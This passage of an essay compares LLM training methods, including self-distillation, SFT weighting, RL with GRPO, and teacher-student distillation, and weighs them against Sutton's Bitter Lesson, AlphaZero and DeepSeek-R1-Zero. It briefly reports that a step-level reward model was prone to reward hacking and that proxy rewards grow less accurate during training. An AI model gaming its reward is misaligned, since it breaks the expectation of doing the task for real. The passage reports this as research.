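$$\sum_t A_t = \log\frac{p(y^{*} \mid x, y)}{p(y^{*} \mid x)}$$

An attempt therefore scores well if reading it makes the reference solution easier to predict. A correct solution that uses an unrelated method might score lower than a flawed attempt that follows the reference's approach. The teacher might also rate a lucky guess highly, since it was given the answer.

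OPSD did slightly better than GRPO with the larger models. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 50.0% before training, 51.3% after GRPO and 52.2% after OPSD. Qwen3-1.7B scored about the same with either method. The stronger result is that OPSD needed much less generated text. It used one attempt per problem, limited to about 2,000 tokens in the main comparison, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Zhao and colleagues report that OPSD used 4 to 8 times fewer tokens overall.

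This training used no separate teacher, but a more powerful model had written the reference solutions. Qwen3-8B averaged 50.0% after SFT on the same solutions. OPSD thus got more from them than SFT did by using them to judge the student's own text, but it still required problems that had already been solved.

Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, use a similar comparison without rollouts. They give more weight to tokens in a demonstration that a model predicts much better when it sees the problem. In the written solution to 17 × 24, suppose the opening "17" has a probability of 0.3 with the problem in view and 0.001 without it. Seeing the problem then reduces the token's surprisal by 83%. After "340 + 68 =", the model can work out "408" without seeing the problem, so this token gets almost no weight, although a mistake there would make the answer wrong. Gu and colleagues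 report better results than ordinary SFT in mathematics and programming, but their weights measure relevance to the prompt, not correctness.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference solutions, only a check of the final answer. In the first phase, the model makes an attempt, receives a pass/fail result and writes a revision, rephrasing the attempt if it was correct and starting over if it was wrong. The researchers keep 6,000 examples with correct revisions for SFT. In the second phase, a frozen copy of the resulting model scores every token of each new attempt, given the full attempt and its pass/fail result.

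| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| SFT on filtered successes | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| First phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

The figures are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics and programming. Most of the gain came from SFT on revisions. Scoring each token added only 2.7 and 1.2 points, though it also halved the length of Qwen's answers. GRPO did worse than filtered SFT here, which may mean the budget was too small to show the full benefit of RL.

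The thousands of scores in the second phase add no information about the right answer beyond the pass/fail result. They are the model's estimates of which tokens mattered, and they can be useful because the model has already learned a lot about arithmetic and code. But if the model can't identify its mistake even when given the failing result, the detailed scores will be no better than the single one.

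### The reward-density principle

If RL is good at finding solutions and dense scores are good at passing them on, a developer with few checkable problems should perhaps use those problems to train a large model with RL, then have it teach the small one. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the reward-density principle in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*. They compared two ways of using about 17,000 mathematics problems to train a small student, Qwen3-1.7B. The first applied GRPO to the student directly. The second applied GRPO to a larger teacher, trained the student on the teacher's answers, and finished with on-policy distillation.

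| How the student learned | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| 8B teacher without further training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| 8B teacher after SFT | 76.9% | 22.1% |
| 1.7B teacher after RL | 76.5% | 20.6% |
| 8B teacher after RL | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| 14B teacher after RL | 78.6% | 24.6% |

Results with the 1.7B teacher help separate the effect of dense scores from the effect of a stronger teacher. This teacher was the same size as the student, and the student trained with it scored only 0.6 points higher on MATH than one trained directly with GRPO, which is within the margin of error. Most of the advantage therefore came from what the larger model learned during RL. Size alone wasn't enough, because the 8B teacher without further training gave worse results than direct GRPO.

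Sang and colleagues found the same order with a Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and with Qwen2.5 models on programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the student scored 87.5% with the original teacher, 87.9% with direct GRPO and 91.2% with a teacher trained with RL.

The teacher after SFT complicates the principle. It had learned from answers by gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, and had no RL of its own in this experiment, but its student still did slightly better than direct GRPO. A teacher therefore needs better knowledge of the task, but it can get some of that knowledge from another model. The experiment's budget doesn't include the training that gave gpt-oss-120B its ability.

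RL on the student can still help in this scheme. Sang and colleagues distilled with half of the problems and then applied GRPO to the student on the other half, which raised its MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Repeating the problems already used for distillation raised it only to 75.7%. Using all the problems to train the teacher gave 79.3%, so the order of the stages mattered less than having a good teacher somewhere in the process.

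Counting the teacher's training, this route takes more compute than direct GRPO on the student. Direct GRPO took about 50 chip-hours, while training the 8B teacher and distilling from it took about four times as much, and the 14B teacher about six times. Sang and colleagues therefore claim that the method makes better use of labelled problems, not of compute. But their results also support a limited claim about compute, because when they gave direct GRPO about four times its original compute, the student reached only 76.1%, compared with 79.3% when distilled from the 8B teacher. Beyond a certain point, more RL apparently stopped improving the small model's answers.

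Distillation takes less compute per student when several students share a teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that training one student directly with GRPO takes one unit of compute, the teacher's RL takes three, and each distillation takes one. Producing one student by distillation then takes four units, but producing ten takes 13, or 1.3 each. A company that sells models in several sizes can divide the teacher's compute among them, and it may have trained the largest one to sell anyway. A developer who needs only one small model and has no access to a suitable teacher has to train the teacher too, and loses most of the advertised savings.

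## What the Bitter Lesson says about the choice

The comparisons so far assume roughly the amount of compute that developers have today. A method that takes too much compute now could still be the best when compute is a thousand times cheaper. Many AI researchers base their view of how cheaper compute affects the choice of method on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL. Supporters of next-token prediction and supporters of RL both cite it.

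### What the essay claims

Sutton argues from history that over 70 years, general methods that could use more computation ended up far ahead of methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of the subject. Compute hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system, and it always helps at first. But such systems eventually stop improving, while compute becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method overtakes them.

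| Field | Early approach | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs built on human understanding of the game | Deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge that reduced the need for search | Search, combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning on huge training sets |
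| Vision | Hand-designed features such as edges | Neural networks with very little built in |

Sutton says search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. He also wants researchers to build in ways of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered.

The essay doesn't rank learning from rewards above learning from examples. The Go programs learned from the results of games, but the speech recognisers learned mostly from recordings that people had transcribed. IBM's German-language profile *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat* quotes Sutton as saying that more computing power helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that might not apply to the next.

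### Next-token prediction as the general method

Many people read the essay as an argument for large language models. Next-token prediction applies one simple loss to any text, and developers have used it to turn vast amounts of compute into better performance. If general methods that use compute work best, developers should keep scaling next-token prediction. The history mostly fits this argument. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* how researchers from GPT-2 onwards kept the same objective and much the same network while adding parameters and web text.

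This argument works only if next-token prediction can continue to use more compute, and for that it needs more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which looked at how to balance model size against data, described the loss by

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no model can avoid. The study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If the supply of text stops growing, a developer can still increase N, but the last term stays the same. In a model with the best balance between size and text, the middle term is β/α times the last one. Making that model infinitely large therefore lowers the loss only as much as training a balanced model on more text, by a factor of

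$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

Patel makes a similar argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and gives a factor of about 10. The exact number depends on the fitted constants, but compute can't replace text indefinitely. Much of the web is also useless for training. Vedder notes that cleaning one large web archive reduced it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, or 12% of its original size.

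Sutton agrees that language models can use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet. He adds that they are a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. It's debatable whether this is the mistake he described in 2019. Nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model, which learns from text much as the speech recognisers learned from recordings. But the text contains what people have already discovered, and Sutton wanted researchers to leave that out.

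### Learning from experience

Sutton reads the lesson as favouring learning from consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that could still improve a strong model. They also argue that text can't contain a theorem or a technology that nobody has discovered yet. A model's own attempts have neither limit. More compute produces more attempts, and a better model can try harder things. If the score comes from what happens in the world, the model can also find strategies that a human judge would have marked down.

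Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Most tasks have no proof checker, so Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurable effects. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's satisfaction could correct the network over time. This would be better than asking an expert whether a fitness plan sounds good. But a step count is an imperfect measure of fitness, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks shows that satisfaction can be a poor correction. Silver and Sutton accept that their approach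 doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

In the interview, Sutton went further and said that a language model is the wrong place to start. Patel had suggested that pre-training gives a model reasonable first guesses, which let it succeed often enough to learn from experience. Sutton replied that a first guess has to be a guess about something true, and that nothing in next-token prediction makes one answer right and another wrong. This objection seems weak, because RL only needs the model to answer correctly some of the time, and the checker can identify the correct answers afterward.

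His other objection is that in every case in the essay, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then switched to a scalable method, but in practice they got locked into the first approach. Developers of language models have at least partly avoided this, since they now use RL heavily.

Sutton also counts much more than an outcome reward as experience. When Patel asked whether a reward contains too little information to learn from, Sutton answered that an agent learns from everything it observes. It predicts what will follow each action and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. The reward is a small but crucial part of this. He would also use a value function, which would let an agent learn from each sign of progress toward a distant goal, as someone starting a company might, instead of waiting ten years for the result.

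GRPO does neither of these things. An agent that learned as Sutton proposes would get a correction for every observation. This resembles next-token prediction on text that the environment produces in response to the agent. His argument therefore counts more against relying on human text than against scoring every token.

### Bias and variance

Millidge reads the lesson in statistical terms. More compute can average away variance, but it can't remove bias, so a noisy signal for the right goal eventually beats a precise signal for a slightly wrong one. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the best change to one parameter from n samples. The average squared error of the estimate is

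$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where b is the bias and σ² the variance of one sample. Suppose next-token training has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, while an outcome reward has no bias and a variance of 10,000. Next-token training is more accurate until n reaches about a million, and after that the outcome reward is. With too few samples, the biased method is the right choice. This matches Sutton's history, in which human knowledge helps at first and later holds a system back.

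The number of samples the outcome reward needs to catch up depends heavily on the bias. If better training text reduces the bias from 0.1 to 0.01, that number is about 100 million.

Millidge's reading also assumes that the outcome reward measures the right goal. If the checker has its own bias, c, the error of the outcome reward is c² + σ²/n. With c = 0.05, the outcome reward still ends up with the lower error after about 1.3 million samples, but with c = 0.2 it never does. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats c as fixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward became less accurate as training moved the language model away from its starting point.

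A developer who accepts this reading can still start with next-token prediction, which gives a precise but biased signal, while the model is far from any useful behaviour. When the remaining error is mostly bias, the developer can switch to the noisy signal from whole-task outcomes. Developers already follow roughly this order.

### What more compute gains on long tasks

For an outcome reward to be the better choice in the long run, the compute it needs must not grow too quickly as tasks get longer. If the number of attempts needed and the length of each attempt both grow in proportion to the length of the task, total compute grows with the square of that length. But if a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right and only a perfect attempt earns a reward, the number of attempts needed doubles with every added step.

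| Increase in compute | Longest task if attempts grow in proportion | Longest task if attempts double with each step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 1,000-fold | 630 steps | 30 steps |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20,000 steps | 40 steps |

The last column leaves out the extra compute needed to make each attempt longer. Even so, if compute doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold increase would take 15 years and add only ten steps, so cheaper compute doesn't make the method practical in this case.

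A trained model has the same problem at greater lengths. If the model makes a fatal mistake at each step with a small probability ε, the length of task it completes once in N attempts is about

$$T \approx \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1% and 1,000 attempts, T is about 690 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this to about 1,380. To reach 1,380 by making more attempts instead, the developer would need a million. So on very long tasks, compute that makes each step more reliable helps far more than compute for extra attempts. Pre-training and RL on shorter tasks both improve the reliability of each step.

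Exponential growth doesn't always make a method fail. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35 before the program discards hopeless ones. Search still succeeded because the program could score an unfinished game, for example by counting the pieces, and each extra move of lookahead improved its play. By contrast, a model trained only on whole-task outcomes earns nothing for getting one step further into a 1,000-step task if it then fails. Process rewards, value functions and curricula are all meant to provide credit for such partial progress.

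### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The strongest evidence for Sutton's reading comes from Go. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to imitate moves from games between strong human players, then improved it by self-play, and in 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, used no human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero.

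Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by leaving out human knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind also changed the network and the search. In a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained the same type of network on human games. This network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-play version was beating it within a day.

However, AlphaGo Zero learned from each move as well as from the result of each game. At each position, it searched ahead and gave every move a probability based on how much the search favoured it. Training then moved the network's own predictions towards those probabilities, using the same kind of loss as next-token prediction. The game's result trained a separate estimate of who would win. The detailed signal for each move came from compute instead of from people, so AlphaGo Zero gives much more support to learning without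 human examples than to learning from a single score at the end.

Go is also an unusually convenient task, because its rules provide a perfect simulator and every finished game has a clear winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They say this is why much of the field turned to human data, which covers a huge range of tasks.

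### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek came closer to that leap in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which learned from outcomes without demonstrations between pre-training and RL. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a required format. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that developers can provide the right incentives instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem.

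DeepSeek also reported two approaches that didn't work. Process rewards failed because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge automatically whether a step was right. A reward model for steps was also prone to reward hacking. AlphaGo-style tree search failed too. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. Limiting the search led to poor solutions, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough value model to guide it.

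This result only partly fits the Bitter Lesson. The simplest method beat two more elaborate ones, but one of those was search, which Sutton names alongside learning as a method that scales. The search failed largely because it lacked a reliable score for unfinished attempts, which chess and Go programs had. DeepSeek also warned that its failures didn't prove the methods couldn't work.

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a base model that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and that already solved about one AIME problem in six. R1-Zero is therefore not a language-model version of AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves. The chess study by Shen and colleagues also provides little evidence that the starting point stops mattering.

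R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the checker rewarded neither readability nor consistency. For R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek went back to next-token training, using a few thousand demonstrations before RL to teach qualities that people wanted but the outcome reward had missed.

### Environments that people build by hand

AlphaZero could generate endless games from one set of rules by playing against itself. A language model needs many different tasks, and people still build most of the environments for them. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers prepare a model to use banking websites by building almost every sequence of steps it might need. An executive at Scale AI told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved RL,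 up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells this work, so the figures describe its own business, not how AI companies divide their compute.

Patel makes the same point about expert data. Companies advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings, and he says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The experts write example solutions and rubrics and explain their reasoning. These examples give the model some chance of success when RL starts. It then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

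This labour could become the limit on RL. Suppose a team spends 100 hours copying a website and writing 200 tasks for it, and the model learns all it can from 1,000 attempts at each task. The environment is then useful for 200,000 rollouts. To usefully spend ten times as much compute, the team would need ten such environments, which would take 1,000 hours of work. The Bitter Lesson depends on the falling price of compute, but the price of expert labour doesn't fall with it.

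Only some of this work is the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. A copied website determines what happens when the model clicks a button, but not which buttons to click, so it is more like the rules of chess than a book of openings. Experts' solutions and explanations are closer to the book of openings. It would fit the essay's argument if RL on copied websites works well with few demonstrations, but if every new skill needs its own experts, developers are repeating the pattern the essay describes.

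Patel gives two good replies to his own concern. AI systems may become good enough at programming to build the environments, so compute would produce tasks as well as attempts. And developers can afford very inefficient training when they spread its cost over billions of user sessions. Neither reply resolves the concern for tasks that a computer can't reproduce at all.

### Tasks that can't be repeated

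In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each get a copy of the same software project, but they can't all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this is one underrated reason models improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He also mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data.

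Copied websites can solve that problem, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times with small changes to see which decision mattered. For GRPO to compare 64 attempts at building a business, someone would have to start 64 businesses, and they would compete in a market that changes while they operate. Even with unlimited compute, the developer would still wait months or years for the rewards.

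This is also a problem for Silver and Sutton's argument, since they want agents to learn from the real world. They point out that a new drug still needs trials that take time, and welcome this as a possible brake on AI's self-improvement. But it also limits how far learning from experience can scale, because more compute can't shorten a clinical trial.

Silver and Sutton propose that an agent could learn more from each real event by building a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and practising inside it. This practice would cost less as compute got cheaper, but errors in the model would mislead the agent. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so the agent has to keep correcting its approximations against real experience.

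AI companies are betting on generalisation instead. If RL on enough repeatable tasks teaches a model to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a session, it may be able to run a business without having practised running one. Patel calls this an open empirical question. The Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that it has fundamental limitations. Sutton is more pessimistic and told Patel that nothing in current deep learning methods makes a network generalise well. His criticism applies to next-token prediction as much as to RL.

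### Sutton's and Silver's companies

Both men have started companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. In a *WIRED* interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source of energy. The comparison fits the limited supply of human data well, but it leaves out the cost of the environments that such systems need. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that by September the company was valued at $5 billion and planned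 to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's goal is an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton therefore expects the better method both to use compute far more efficiently and to benefit from more of it.

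Sutton and Javed also told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data, meaning training data that AI systems generate, is "a big mistake". Patel describes RL on language models as a kind of synthetic data generation, because the developer uses a checker to find the model's good attempts and then trains the model on them. Under that description, Sutton and Javed's objection might apply to much of what developers now call RL.

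The companies' funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but not that it works. In Jin's *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), an interview for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Sutton said he was disappointed by the industry's focus on human data over the past eight years, and that the arrival of agents was a turning point. He expects learning from experience to be as widely accepted in another eight years as large language models are today. If he is also right that the method works, someone will by then have built a broadly capable agent without starting from human text. Nobody had done this when he and Silver wrote in 2025.
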